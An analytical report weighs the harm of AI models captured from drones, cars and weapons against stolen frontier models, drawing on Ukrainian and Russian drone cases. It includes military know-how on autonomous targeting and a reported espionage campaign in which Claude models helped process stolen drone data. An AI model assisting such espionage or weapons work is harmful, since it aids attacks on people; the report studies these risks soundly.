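# How Much AI Models Captured in Cars, Robots and Weapons Matter Compared with Stolen Frontier Models

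## What is being compared: a captured machine's model and a stolen frontier model

Model theft occurs when someone obtains a trained artificial intelligence (AI) model that its owner never meant them to have. The term covers very different losses. In one case, an army's drone comes down largely intact behind enemy lines, and the enemy gets a working target detector. In another, an intruder breaks into an AI laboratory's servers and steals a frontier model, a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability of its time. How much these losses differ depends on how much harm each causes, who suffers it and how long it lasts.

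In both cases the thief is after the weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who has the weights and the architecture, which is the plan for how those numbers combine, can run the model without the training data or the computers used to train it.

### Models on machines and models in data centres

An embedded model runs on a computer inside a car, robot or weapon, and usually does one narrow job. A detector draws a labelled box around each object in a camera image that belongs to a kind it was trained on. A tracker follows one chosen object from frame to frame. A terrain-matching navigator compares the ground below with stored images to work out the machine's position without satellite signals. A driving network turns camera images into steering and braking.

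*A Review of Confidentiality Threats Against Embedded Neural Network Models* (Joud, Moëllic and colleagues, 2021) gives power consumption, delay and privacy as reasons for running these models on the machine itself. Sending every image to a distant server uses energy, takes time and exposes the data on the way. In war, jamming can also cut the link altogether. *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes Russian V2U drones that lack the parts for an operator link but carry enough computing power to run perception and decision software on board. The hardware can be an ordinary commercial product. Faragasso's *Russian Lancet-3 Kamikaze Drone Filled with Foreign Parts* reports that a teardown of a Lancet-3, a Russian attack drone, found a Jetson TX2, a compact computer module made by the chip maker Nvidia.

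Physical capture matters because a machine that has to work without a link must carry its weights with it. Physical capture means getting possession of the machine, whether by purchase, theft, crash or battlefield recovery. The new holder can study the machine for as long as it likes without the owner watching. It can also do things that a remote user cannot, such as measuring the chip's power draw and electromagnetic emissions while the model runs. Joud and colleagues treat these measurements as a second line of attack alongside the model's inputs and outputs. The holder may still fail to get the weights, since the maker may have encrypted them. The copy on the device may also differ a little from the original, because engineers often round the weights to fit a small chip.

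Frontier models normally run in data centres. Customers send in text or images and get answers back, while the weights stay there. A thief has to break in over the network or recruit an insider, then move a very large file out past security staff. The laboratory may catch the theft partway through, whereas an army can do very little to stop the enemy from taking the model in a drone that has come down behind enemy lines.

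Joud and colleagues also separate two things that a thief may want from an embedded model. One is its performance, which gives the thief a working detector without the expense of training one. The other is inside knowledge, which makes it much easier to find inputs that fool the model. In a war, that knowledge can be used to develop countermeasures, such as decoys or disguises, that make an opponent's system fail or miss. A captured detector can therefore hurt its owner even if the captor never runs it in a weapon.

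### Size and training compute

Developers call a model's weights "parameters", and a model's storage size is the number of parameters times the bytes each one takes up. A detector with 3 million parameters at 2 bytes each takes up 6 megabytes (MB), roughly the size of a couple of phone photographs. *Ultralytics YOLO26* (Jocher, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) presents a family of free-to-download detectors with 2.4 million to 55.7 million parameters, or about 5 MB to 111 MB at 2 bytes per parameter. *Real-time Object Detection and Associated Hardware Accelerators Targeting Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) lists older detectors on small Nvidia boards, with files from 4 MB to about 200 MB.

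A frontier model's size is harder to establish, because developers rarely disclose it. Epoch AI had to infer the training compute of several models in its list of the largest training runs, *Models over 1e25 FLOP*, from their test scores. An open-weight model, whose developer has published the weights for download, is better for comparison. *Kimi K2* (2025), a technical report from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, gives the total size of the company's language model as 1 trillion parameters. At 2 bytes each, they take up 2 terabytes (TB), about 330,000 times the size of the 6 MB detector.

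An open-weight model is probably a fair stand-in for a secret one in terms of size. Kimi K3, the successor to Kimi K2, has 2.8 trillion parameters. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) puts it very near the frontier at release, second only to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on one test of office-style work. Closed models have advanced since then, and some may be several times larger. File size also depends on the precision of the weights. Moonshot AI's model card, *Kimi K3*, lists 4-bit weights, which make the file about 1.4 TB, while 2 bytes per parameter would make it 5.6 TB. A factor of four in either direction hardly matters when the gap is a factor of 330,000.

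Larger files take longer to steal. Over a 100-megabit-per-second connection, copying 6 MB takes about half a second and copying 2 TB takes about 44 hours, which is why RAND (2024) counts the size of frontier models as an advantage for defenders.

Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that training takes, differs by even more. In a language model each active parameter accounts for about two operations per token (a token is a fragment of a word) when the model reads text, and about four more when training adjusts the weights. The usual estimate is therefore

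training operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens.

The estimate counts only active parameters because models like Kimi K2 use only some of their parameters to process each token. Kimi K2 uses 32 billion of its trillion parameters per token and was trained on 15.5 trillion tokens, so the estimate is 6 × 32 billion × 15.5 trillion, or about 3 × 10²⁴ operations. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a larger open-weight model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with 49 billion active parameters and 33 trillion training tokens, which gives about 10²⁵ operations.

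The same reasoning works for a detector. The smallest YOLO26 model needs 5.4 billion operations to process one image, and training on that image takes roughly three times as many, about 16 billion. Jocher and colleagues trained it for 150 passes over Objects365, which has about 600,000 labelled training images, and then for 245 passes over COCO, which has about 118,000. In total, the model processed about 120 million images, counting repeats, which took about 2 × 10¹⁸ operations.

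| Model | Parameters | Size at 2 bytes each | Training operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO26, smallest | 2.4 million | 4.8 MB | about 2 × 10¹⁸ |
| YOLO26, largest | 55.7 million | 111 MB | about 5 × 10¹⁹ |
| Kimi K2 | 1 trillion | 2 TB | about 3 × 10²⁴ |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 3.2 TB | about 10²⁵ |

Training Kimi K2 took about six orders of magnitude (factors of ten) more computation than training the smallest detector. Epoch AI estimates that the largest training run known to it, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, more than eight orders of magnitude above the detector. It also finds that training compute for frontier language models has grown roughly fivefold a year since 2020. A single processor sustaining 10¹⁴ operations a second would take under six hours to train the detector and about 950 years to train Kimi K2. Small models use such chips less efficiently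 than this assumes, and all the estimates leave out failed runs and experiments, but no plausible correction would close the gap.

The arithmetic measures how much computing it would take to train the model again. That affects how serious a loss is, because a model that anyone can rebuild in a day is hardly worth stealing. But the arithmetic leaves out the work of collecting the data. An army might need only an afternoon to train a detector on thermal footage of enemy armour, but a year of fighting to gather the footage. A rival without that footage could not catch up by buying more chips.

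### Marginal gain and expected loss

How much worse off is the world, or the owner, because a particular actor now has the model? Not by all the harm that the actor could do with it, since some of that harm was possible anyway. The quantity that matters is the marginal gain:

marginal gain = harm possible with the model − harm possible with the best substitute.

The substitute is the best thing the actor could use without the lost model. It might be a free download, a paid service, a model of the actor's own or a human pilot with a video link. Say a group recovers a drone whose detector picks out the right vehicle eight times in ten, and a published detector, after some tuning, would manage seven. The capture lets the group pick out one more vehicle in ten. If the lost model is already public, the substitute is that same model, which is why RAND sees no value in guarding particular copies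 of it.

The value of a captured model depends on who the actor is and what it wants. A state with its own drone industry has better substitutes than a small armed group, so the same wreck is worth less to it as something to copy. For an opponent who wants to fool the detector, the captured model should be compared with what the opponent could learn by watching the drones fly and trying out decoys, rather than with a free download.

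Marginal gain alone does not rank losses, because some are far more likely than others, spread further or last longer. One expression puts these together:

expected loss = probability of loss × marginal gain × reach × duration.

A lost door key illustrates all four factors. The probability of loss is the chance that an item gets into the wrong hands in a given period, and a key carried out every evening is more likely to go missing than one kept in a drawer. Marginal gain is small if the finder could have climbed in through an open window. Reach is the number of targets the loss exposes, which is one flat for a tenant's key and the whole building for the caretaker's master key. Duration is how long the advantage lasts, which for a key is until someone changes the lock.

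Marginal gain has to be a rate, such as the extra harm per target per week, or the multiplication counts reach and duration twice. Suppose a tenant has a 50% chance of losing a key this year, and changing the lock takes a week. If the harm is one unit per flat per week, the tenant's expected loss is 0.5 × 1 flat × 1 week, or 0.5 units. The caretaker has only a 1% chance of losing the master key, but it opens 200 flats and replacing the locks takes four weeks. That expected loss is 0.01 × 200 flats × 4 weeks, or 8 units, which is sixteen times the tenant's. If any factor is close to zero, the product is too, however alarming the other factors look.

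Nobody can estimate these factors precisely for a captured drone, let alone for a frontier model. Some are uncertain by a factor of ten or more, and the gain usually shrinks over the period as substitutes improve, so the expression has to use an average. It is still useful for finding where two people disagree. One may think that theft is unlikely and the other that the model offers little more than its substitutes, and different evidence would settle each point.

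### Who has to judge, and two errors

Weapons programmes face the question whenever they decide what to put on a machine that may not come back. They can encrypt the weights, hold the best model in reserve or arrange for the device to destroy itself. Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s AI drone can’t be jammed or detected* (2026) reports that a Russian Molniya drone brought down over Ukraine had a separate detonation circuit, triggered by opening the top cover, to destroy the drone before anyone could examine it. Its designers evidently thought the contents worth protecting. But protection has drawbacks, and a programme that holds back a detector for fear of capture can't use it to hit targets.

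Car and robot makers sell the machine to anyone who pays, so for them the probability of capture is close to one. They can still manage whether the weights can be read and how much they are worth to whoever reads them. Laboratories have to decide how heavily to guard their weights and whether to publish them at all. Governments set the rules for all of these, and they also count harms that the owner does not bear. A laboratory may think of a theft mainly as lost revenue while a government worries about what the thief does next, so their estimates of the total harm can differ without either being wrong.

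One easy mistake is to treat every leaked model as a catastrophe. This counts all the harm an enemy could do with the model, including harm it could do anyway with a substitute. The mistake can lead an army to spend heavily on hiding a detector little better than one its enemy can download for free. It also draws money and attention away from the few models whose loss would be hard to undo.

The second error is to treat small models as harmless because they are small. The expression for expected loss doesn't include size. Size is a rough guide to how many different things a model can do and what it would cost to rebuild, but a model that does only one thing can still kill people if that thing is guiding a weapon. In July 2026, a Russian drone guided by a minicomputer worth a few hundred dollars killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia, according to Meduza's *NYT* (2026). Those deaths are evidence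 of the harm possible with a small model, but whether capturing such a drone would give someone a new ability to kill depends on what that person could already have built or bought.

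## Establishing what a captured device gives up

An army that recovers an enemy drone doesn't always recover the model inside it. It may get a burnt circuit board or a working computer whose files open easily. Journalists tend to call both a capture, although in the first case the drone's owner has lost only hardware.

### Five things a captor may recover

A captor may recover the hardware, the code with its list of target classes, the stored maps, the working weights, and the means to retrain the model. Recovering one doesn't guarantee recovering the rest, since a maker could, for instance, encrypt the weights but leave the maps readable.

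Hardware is the easiest to get, because circuit boards often survive a crash. Markings on the chips help the captor trace the suppliers, and the type of board roughly limits the size of the model it could run. If the board still works, the captor can reuse it in its own machines. But the same board can run a detector, a navigator, both or neither, so the board alone does not show which software it ran.

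The code and class list show what the machine looks for. For each box a detector draws, its network produces one score per class, and a short list elsewhere in the software matches each score to a name such as "truck" or "fuel tank". Other code sets how high a score has to be before the machine acts on it. A captor who reads these files can work out which sites need protection. The list doesn't show how well the machine finds its targets, though, because a drone that finds nine trucks in ten could carry the same list as one that finds two in ten.

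The map images stored in a terrain-matching navigator show the captor which area the operators planned to fly over, and perhaps the route. That information goes out of date quickly, because the operators can load different images for the next flight.

With working weights, the captor can run the model. It can measure how often the detector finds a truck, try it on pictures of its own vehicles, or put it into its own drones. How freely it can do this depends on the form of the copy. Engineers often compile a model for one kind of chip, and a compiled copy runs well on a matching board but is harder to alter. A captor may also get the captured computer to run the model without being able to read the weights. It can then test that one detector but can't copy it, and it loses the detector if the board fails.

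The means to retrain a model are the developers' labelled images, training code and tests. An army can use them to add a new kind of target, or to adapt a detector to snow or a different camera. A drone can fly without them, so a wreck rarely contains them. Lacking the original data slows a captor down, but if it has the weights in an editable form, it can still adjust them with images it labels itself. This usually takes far fewer images than the original training did.

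### The Molniya drones in Zaporizhzhia

The fullest public account of a captured model's surroundings concerns the Molniya, a cheap fixed-wing attack drone that Russia builds in large numbers. On 6 July 2026, one exploded near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, a Ukrainian city about 14 kilometres from the front. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) reports that operators directed the drone to the station and that its onboard software selected the target by itself in the last stretch of flight. The developers had reportedly trained the software to recognise propane tanks. The drone failed to get round a nearby building and exploded close to people sheltering there, killing Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men, Oleksii Svirin and Roman Karpii. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS called it the first documented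 case of a Russian drone with autonomous targeting killing civilians.

DroneXL's *Nvidia Chip Guided the Russian AI Drone That Killed Three Ukrainians* (2026) recounts that on 3 July Serhii Beskrestnov, a radio specialist who advises Ukraine's defence minister, described a Molniya drone that had struck a Ukrainian facility with a camera and a computer on board but no control antenna. The missing antenna first led Ukrainian specialists to suspect that the drone was autonomous. Nobody had yet identified the computer. TechRadar's *Autonomous AI Russian 'Molniya' drone could be using the Nvidia Jetson Orin* treated both the drone's autonomy and its use of a Jetson Orin as possibilities. The Jetson Orin is a successor to the Nvidia module in the Lancet-3.

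The Molniyas that struck Zaporizhzhia had no antennas either. The drone that killed the three people was flying in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting. According to ZN.UA's *Повністю автономний дрон-вбивця випробувано в Україні*, a Ukrainian summary of the *New York Times* investigation that broke the story, air defence commanders inferred autonomy from the missing antennas and the Nvidia Jetson modules, and further investigation confirmed it. The inference needed confirming because a drone without an antenna can fly to preset coordinates on an ordinary autopilot, as DroneXL points out, though such a drone would have little use for a Jetson.

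The confirmation came from files on the module, which had no encryption. Ukrainian officials said their experts could view both the terrain images used for navigation and the code showing which kinds of object the system would attack. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine* reports that modules from intact test drones also lacked encryption.

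It is less clear whether the investigators also recovered working weights. The published accounts do not report that anyone ran the model or measured how often it found a propane tank. dev.ua, a Ukrainian technology site, describes code with "target templates", while The Insider describes code showing categories of objects. Either phrase could refer to a list of names that the investigators read without accessing the network.

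Even so, the weights were very probably on board, since the drone had no link to a computer elsewhere. A team that could open the maps on an unencrypted module could most likely copy the other files too. Crash damage might have ruined some files, but Meduza reports that several of the drones failed to detonate and stayed largely intact. Ukraine would also have good reason to keep quiet about a working copy, because an announcement would prompt Russia to change the model. Russia's developers should assume that Ukraine has a copy. Outsiders have reason to think so too, but it has not been established.

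There is no sign that Ukraine obtained the means to retrain the model. Vadym Kushnikov of the Kharkiv Aviation Institute told the *New York Times* that the weapon's makers had trained it in simulation, and there would be no reason to put the simulator on the drone. A list of the classes a model recognises shows what its developers chose, but not why. Local air defence officials said the autonomous tests concentrated on petrol pumps, propane tanks and military recruitment offices, but they did not know why Russia had picked those targets.

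The lack of encryption is odd, given that the Molniya with the booby-trapped cover had a self-destruct circuit. The two drones may have come from different batches, or the designers may have relied on the explosive to destroy the files. If it fails to go off, nothing else protects them.

### The same computer in other Russian weapons

Ukrainian investigators have tied the Jetson Orin to three other Russian weapons, and they have published much less about what the modules contained.

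Analysts have described the V2U drone in the most detail. According to DroneXL's account of a teardown by HUR, Ukraine's military intelligence agency, in June 2025, the module sat on a carrier board from the Chinese company Leetop. The drone navigated by terrain matching. CSIS reports that in combat, V2Us selected targets without an operator and used visual markings to fly in coordinated groups. Analysts therefore have a fair idea of what the software does. But they could have learned most of this by examining the parts and watching the flights, and it doesn't show that HUR read the class list or copied a network.

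Captured V2U drones may not all carry the same model. According to DroneXL, Russia allowed self-targeting on some V2U flights only in the last stretch, after a human had picked the objective, and tested full self-targeting on others. Beskrestnov believes Russia has been using the V2U to train the network it now puts in the Molniya. If so, an intact module from either drone could reveal a good deal about the other, and Russia would have to consider both fleets when assessing what a capture has exposed.

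DroneXL reports only that the MS001, a version of the Shahed long-range attack drone, contained the board. HUR announced on 12 August 2026 that it had found a Jetson Orin in the S-71M Monokhrom, a new cruise missile. The Insider notes that the module's markings date it to March 2025, well after Western countries had restricted such exports to Russia. The date helps investigators trace how the boards get there, but it doesn't show what the board computed, which could have been target recognition, navigation from camera images or something else.

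DroneXL calls the Jetson "the thing that decides", which fits the Molniya but goes too far for the missile. The same article makes the sounder point that a chip on a board is evidence only of the hardware. Investigators could learn more than that about the Molniya because they could read the files.

### The Hornet

The Hornet is an American attack drone that Ukraine uses to hit Russian supply routes, and the two sides disagree about what Russia has obtained from it. It is made by Perennial Autonomy, a company owned by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. Janes, a defence intelligence publisher, reports that the company developed the AI guidance in-house and that most Ukrainian Hornet strikes have used that guidance. Euromaidan Press' daily review for 23 May 2026, *Russo-Ukrainian war, day 1549*, says that Russia captured a Hornet but that the drone's "secrets stay safe". The outlet's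 *Russia captures Hornet AI drone that Ukraine uses to cut logistics*, citing the Ukrainian site Defense Express, says that Russian forces took the captured drone apart but did not get the software that makes it work.

The Russians had learned a lot about the hardware by then. Shumlianskyi (2026), in *American Hornet*, compiled what Russian analysts had published about the debris. They had identified the motor, the battery, two daytime cameras (one facing forward and one down), the satellite receiver, the radio bands and a programmable self-destruct mode. They had mostly inferred what they knew about the recognition system from watching it work. The cameras let the drone acquire a target from about 300 to 500 metres. Some drones had switched from a vehicle to infantry, which suggested that small groups of soldiers were on the target list. Others had missed because the automatic lock-on didn't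 account for small obstacles.

None of this required any files from the drone, but the Russians may still have had some. Shumlianskyi used only material that was already public, to avoid helping them, so his article would leave out any software they had obtained secretly.

Russian claims have grown since. In July, RuNews24.ru, a strongly partisan outlet, said in *Вскрытие «Хорнета» шокировало* (2026) that Russian electronic warfare specialists had forced down an undamaged Hornet and that engineers had examined its algorithms. In October, Dmitry Kuzyakin, chief designer at the Russian drone centre TsKBR, gave a more specific description, reported in Lenta.ru's *Миф об «умном ИИ» в дроне ВСУ Hornet развеяли* (2026). He said that the drone has its starting point and the direction and distance to fly, turns along a road already marked in its map, and then searches for the types of object in its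 database. This description does not show that Russian engineers had read the drone's files, because an engineer could also have worked it out by watching enough Hornets hunt along roads.

On 6 December Kuzyakin went much further, telling the Russian news agency TASS that the engineers had opened the Hornet's "brains", as relayed by Mironov (2026) in *Российские инженеры взломали мозг украинского дрона "Хорнет"*. He said they had put the brains into a "cybernetic sleep", in which the drone flew simulated missions and found and destroyed simulated targets until the engineers understood how it worked. Life.ru's *Сон разума* (2026) reports from the same interview that the engineers gained access to software protocols, libraries and data sets.

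If this is true, Russia has run the Hornet's model, which is more than Ukraine has publicly said it did with the Molniya. Simulating flight on the drone's own computer would let engineers study its behaviour for as long as they liked, even if they couldn't copy the weights. "Libraries" and "data sets" could mean anything from ordinary program files to the class list or the maps. Kuzyakin offered no recording, file or test result, and as a designer of Russian drones he has an interest in appearing to have mastered the best American one. His claim doesn't necessarily contradict the report from May, since the Russians had more than six months after it to work on further wrecks.

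Commentators soon built on the claim. In Lenta.ru's *В России высказались о копировании технологий США* (2026), the military analyst Yuri Knutov predicted that Russia would learn the drone's radio frequencies and could adapt its machine vision, which he connected with American technology for studying the surface of Mars. The article gives no evidence for that connection. Learning the frequencies would gain Russia little, since Russian analyses of debris had already listed the bands by May.

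The number of wrecks deserves more attention than any one announcement. Ukraine has flown Hornets since the spring of 2025, and Shumlianskyi says that the Russians have collected a large number of remains. Every drone with the same software version carries the same model, so a single readable copy is enough. If each wreck has a probability p of yielding one, and the wrecks are independent, then

probability of at least one readable copy among n wrecks = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

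If each wreck has an independent 1% chance of yielding the model, the chance that at least one of 300 wrecks does is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. Independence is a fair assumption if the files survive by luck, such as when a self-destruct charge fails, but a poor one if the same encryption protects every drone, because then 300 wrecks may yield no more than the first. An owner that relies on self-destruction should therefore expect a captor to recover the model eventually, while one that relies on sound encryption may keep it secret even after losing hundreds of drones.

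Ukraine has also tried to make captured drones harder and riskier to reuse. In April 2025 Forbes reported on a Russian social media video whose speaker complained of malware in captured Ukrainian drones. Some of it was said to burn out USB ports or block reprogramming of the chip, and some to let Ukrainians take over a reused drone or find its operator. The evidence is thin, but the measures make sense for small drones that either side can repair and fly again. They protect the hardware more than the model, because someone who only wants to study the files doesn't have to fly the drone.

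### A car's computer

Researchers who take apart a car they have bought can publish what they find. In December 2023 three doctoral researchers at the Technical University of Berlin (TU Berlin), Niclas Kühnapfel, Christian Werling and Hans Niklas Jacob, told the Chaos Communication Congress in Hamburg that they had gained full control of the computer that runs Autopilot, Tesla's driver assistance system. They recovered program code, user data and cryptographic keys from it. That control also puts the driving networks within reach, although the team did not show a copied network driving another car. Tesla's newer cars have later computers, and the 2023 work doesn't show whether those are vulnerable too. Tesla has also replaced its driving software many times, so networks from 2023 would be well out of date. But the older computers are still on the road, and the work remains good evidence that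 a carmaker can't assume a car's computer is secure against someone who has the car.

### Theft from the maker

A rival can also target the company that built the machine. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), Anthropic's September report on abuse of its Claude models, describes a group that targeted more than 20 organisations, many of them connected with Ukraine or with military drones. Anthropic calls the group GTG-20006 and attributes its work to Russian espionage. It says this is consistent with public reporting that links the group to Midnight Blizzard, hackers whom the US government ties to Russia's foreign intelligence service.

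The group exported the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone components and targeted a military drone maker. It also stole the complete software development kit for a drone vision system, which contains the tools and program libraries engineers need to build on the system. The group then spent several days working out the system's design from the finished software. It recovered the architecture, the list of hardware parts, the suppliers and details of an unannounced product.

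Anthropic's list includes neither weights nor training data. The kit may still have contained them, since vision kits often come with sample models, but there's no evidence that the group obtained a detector of any value. The theft did reveal a product that nobody had flown yet, which no captured drone could have done. A maker's own network is also where a thief would find the training data and code needed to retrain a model. And the owner may not notice a theft of this kind, whereas an army usually knows when a drone hasn't come back.

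Anthropic says that the group used AI at every point in its operations, including to extract and organise hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data, and that the misuse involved the Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models rather than the company's strongest. It does not say how much of the reverse-engineering Claude did. Kuzyakin also credited "neural-network" hacking algorithms with opening the Hornet, but did not explain what they did.

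This matters for captured machines because obscurity has been the main protection for some of them. Unfamiliar code in an undocumented format used to take a skilled engineer weeks to understand, and many wrecks did not justify the effort. As AI reduces that effort, captors can examine devices they would once have ignored. Sound encryption holds up better because someone who can read code quickly still needs the key.

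### How far to trust the accounts

Most of these accounts come from parties at war, and several that look independent share a source. The Insider, DroneXL, Meduza, Tom's Hardware and ZN.UA all drew on a *New York Times* investigation of the Molniya, so they add little evidence beyond it. Mironov and Life.ru reported the same TASS interview.

The table sorts the war cases and the GTG-20006 theft by what the captor or thief is known or said to have obtained.

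| Case | Hardware | Code or class list | Maps | Working weights | Means to retrain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molniya | Reporters photographed it, Nvidia confirmed the module | Ukrainian officials say they read it | Ukrainian officials say they viewed them | No report | No report |
| V2U | HUR teardown | No report | Drone used them, contents not public | No report | No report |
| Shahed MS001 | Ukrainian reports | No report | No report | No report | No report |
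| S-71M | HUR published the markings | No report | No report | No report | No report |
| Hornet | Russian photographs of debris | Russian designer claims access to libraries and data | Russian designer describes a stored route | Russian designer claims to have run the system | No report |
| GTG-20006 | Parts list only | Anthropic reports theft of the whole kit | No report | No report | No report |

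The hardware column is the most reliable. Photographs are hard to dispute, and in the Molniya case the manufacturer, which has no stake in Ukraine's account, identified its own product. Nvidia confirmed to the *New York Times* that the pictures showed a Jetson Orin, although the finding embarrassed it, and added that it doesn't sell the modules in Russia and cannot track every resale. The reporters photographed modules in the wreckage of two Molniyas, but Meduza notes that the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people does not appear in the article.

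Ukrainian officials' account of the Molniya's files is weaker evidence, because outsiders haven't been able to check the contents. It is still fairly credible, because the details are specific and fit both the missing antennas and the pattern of attacks on petrol stations. The officials also said they didn't understand the choice of targets, which they would have had little reason to add to an invented story. Ukraine benefits from publicity about Western chips in Russian weapons, but that gives it more reason to exaggerate the Nvidia board's role than to make up a list of classes.

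The column for weights has only one entry, which comes from the weakest source. The blanks in the rest of the column are hard to interpret because both armies have reasons to hide a success. An army that can run its opponent's detector benefits most while the opponent keeps using it, so the most damaging captures may go unannounced. An army that has failed may claim success so that its opponent wastes time replacing a model that was never at risk.

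A captor could provide better evidence by showing the model's output on test images, which the owner could compare with its own copy's output. An independent laboratory could also examine the module and report which files it holds. Neither has happened in public for any of these weapons. Based on what is known, Ukraine seems much more likely than not to have a usable copy of a Molniya model, given an unencrypted module and several largely intact drones. The chance that Russia has the Hornet's weights in a form it can copy is probably below even, though Kuzyakin's claim makes that harder to dismiss than it was in May.

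The owners are better placed to establish what a captured device gives up. Perennial Autonomy knows whether it encrypted the weights and where the key is, and Russia's developers know what they left on the Jetson. An owner that left its weights readable on machines that regularly fall into enemy hands should treat them as lost from the first intact capture, without waiting for the enemy to say it has them.

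## Judging what a group gains by copying the model

An owner that assumes a model is lost has to judge what others could do with a copy. A militia, cartel, terrorist cell or poor state would want to put the model in its own weapons. The group gains only to the extent that those weapons are better than the ones it could have built anyway, so the judgement starts with what anyone can already download or buy.

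### Free and commercial substitutes

A drone that steers itself onto a target needs a detector to find the target, software to fly the aircraft and a computer to run both. The YOLO26 detectors are free, and COCO, one of the image sets used to train them, has labels for people, cars, buses and trucks. ArduPilot, a free open-source autopilot, keeps an aircraft stable and follows a planned route. The computer is cheap too. Militarnyi's *Ukrainian Military Analyze Russian Drone Equipped with MV Tech* describes a Russian drone that Ukrainian troops recovered in the Kherson region. It was a first-person-view (FPV) drone, a type that a pilot flies by watching its camera feed, and it carried an Orange Pi 5, a hobbyist computer that costs $120 to $150, about a third of the price of an ordinary FPV drone.

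Ukraine's own engineers rely heavily on parts like these. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, which draws on dozens of interviews with officials and manufacturers, reports that engineers increasingly adapt open-source vision software instead of writing their own. This saves time and keeps down the cost of drones that will be destroyed when they are used. One company, ZIR System, makes a kit about the size of a bar of soap, with a camera, a computer and a detector that the company trained on openly available data. The kit can recognise infantry, artillery and vehicles from minivans to tanks, and lock on from 1 km away. The company uses ArduPilot for navigation.

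Another Ukrainian company, The Fourth Law, mass-produces a guidance module that costs about $50 to $100. The pilot picks a target and flips a switch, and the software flies the drone the last stretch. The company works with Ukrainian drone makers, so a cartel couldn't simply order the modules. But dozens of manufacturers already install them, so some will probably reach other buyers.

CSIS's interviewees estimated that 10 to 20% of strikes succeed without this kind of guidance and 70 to 80% succeed with it. A group uses an average of 1 ÷ (success rate) drones per hit, so raising the rate from 15% to 75% cuts the number from about 6.7 to 1.3. If a group reached 50% with free parts, it would need two drones per hit, 4.7 fewer than without guidance, and a captured model that reached 75% would save another 0.7. If the free parts got the group only to 20%, it would need five drones per hit, and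 the captured model would save 3.7.

A group may also manage without any model. AI guidance mainly protects a drone against jamming, and a drone that trails a fibre-optic cable has no radio link to jam. The cable limits the drone's range and movement but requires no training data. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025) describes how Russia built up its fibre-optic drones while its machine vision was still immature.

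### What the substitutes lack

COCO has no label for a tank or a howitzer, and most of its photographs show things from near eye level. Labelled aerial images of military targets are much scarcer. According to CSIS, no product on the market could classify Russian equipment in drone footage when Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. Ukrainian volunteers, who later became the defence ministry's Avengers team, brought in other volunteers and private companies to label images to a common standard. They also built a separate test set that shows the same tank in different colours, under camouflage, in bushes and behind anti-drone netting, so developers can check how well a model performs on hard cases.

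This work relies on far more footage than any militia could collect. *On the Horizon*, an article on drone terrorism from the Combating Terrorism Center at the US military academy West Point, reports that the Avengers system was spotting about 12,000 pieces of Russian equipment a week. Approved companies can train models on selected parts of the ministry's data, but only inside a protected system.

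Still, a lot of combat footage is public, and ZIR managed with open data. But published video is biased because armies like to post their hits, so it rarely shows the vehicles that a drone flew past without noticing. A detector trained on such clips might find a tank on an open road and miss the same tank under a net. Its makers might not know this, because they would have no labelled hard cases to test it on.

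Field testing is harder to replace than images. The Institute for the Study of War reported that in May 2025 a Ukrainian manufacturer, who had been testing machine vision for almost two years, told a journalist it was still "raw". The drones had trouble following moving targets, and their cameras could not recognise targets at 500 metres. ZIR's 1 km figure is twice that distance, presumably because it reflects good conditions and the maker's view of its own product. Russia had similar trouble. In footage from January 2024, a Lancet-3 locked onto an armoured vehicle, then turned aside at the last moment and hit a pile of debris.

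Ukraine has since solved much of the problem. Trench Art, a newsletter about the war, reports that AI targeting reached short-range FPV drones on a large scale in 2025 and longer-range fixed-wing drones in 2026. But Ukraine builds drones by the million and can learn from thousands of failed flights. A group with thirty drones loses a noticeable part of its arsenal each time a test destroys one, so a captured model is very valuable to the group if it lets them skip those tests.

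### Whether a copy works on a different drone

Copied weights hold whatever the network learned from its combat images. Much of the tuning and testing, however, belonged to the original machine. The lens alone can make a big difference. The number of pixels that a target covers is roughly

pixels across the target = image width in pixels × target width ÷ (2 × distance × tan(half the angle of view)).

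In an image 640 pixels wide, a 6-metre truck seen side-on from 500 metres covers about 14 pixels through a lens with a 30-degree view and about 4 through the 90-degree lens of a cheap FPV camera. A detector trained on images from the first camera has had few examples of trucks that small, so with the second it may not detect the truck until the drone is much closer.

In early 2022 the Avengers team trained its models on footage from fixed cameras beside main roads, where Russian columns were moving. CSIS reports that those models became less useful when the fighting shifted and the footage came from drones instead, and the team had to change its approach. It now prefers small models, each for a particular kind of footage, because they are more accurate than one model for everything. A copy of such a specialised model is less useful to a group with a different kind of camera.

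A group that copies the detector also needs software to turn the detector's boxes into steering commands that suit the drone's weight, speed and motors. ZIR's engineers, who have the source code and training data, take from several weeks to a month to fit their kit to a new type of drone. A group working from a copy has neither, so it is unlikely to be faster unless it also copies the airframe and the computer. It can do that, since CSIS says that adversaries can replicate hardware designs within weeks, but it must then find the same parts.

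The copied model may also be trained to detect the wrong targets. Armies train detectors to find their enemy's equipment, and it is usually that enemy who captures the drone. A Hornet's model presumably learned to find Russian trucks, so it would be less useful to Russia. There is some overlap, because Russia and Ukraine both use many Soviet-designed vehicles. The model would be more useful to a group fighting an army with Russian vehicles, but that group would first have to obtain the drone or a copy of its files.

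Adding new targets to a copied network is difficult because the network uses the same weights for all its classes, so training it on pictures of a new vehicle also changes how it responds to the old ones. If the training set has no examples of the old targets, the network gradually stops recognising them, an effect researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Detectors also learn to ignore old targets that appear unlabelled in the new pictures, because training treats them as background. A group can avoid both problems by collecting and labelling pictures of the old targets, but it hoped copying the model would save it that work.

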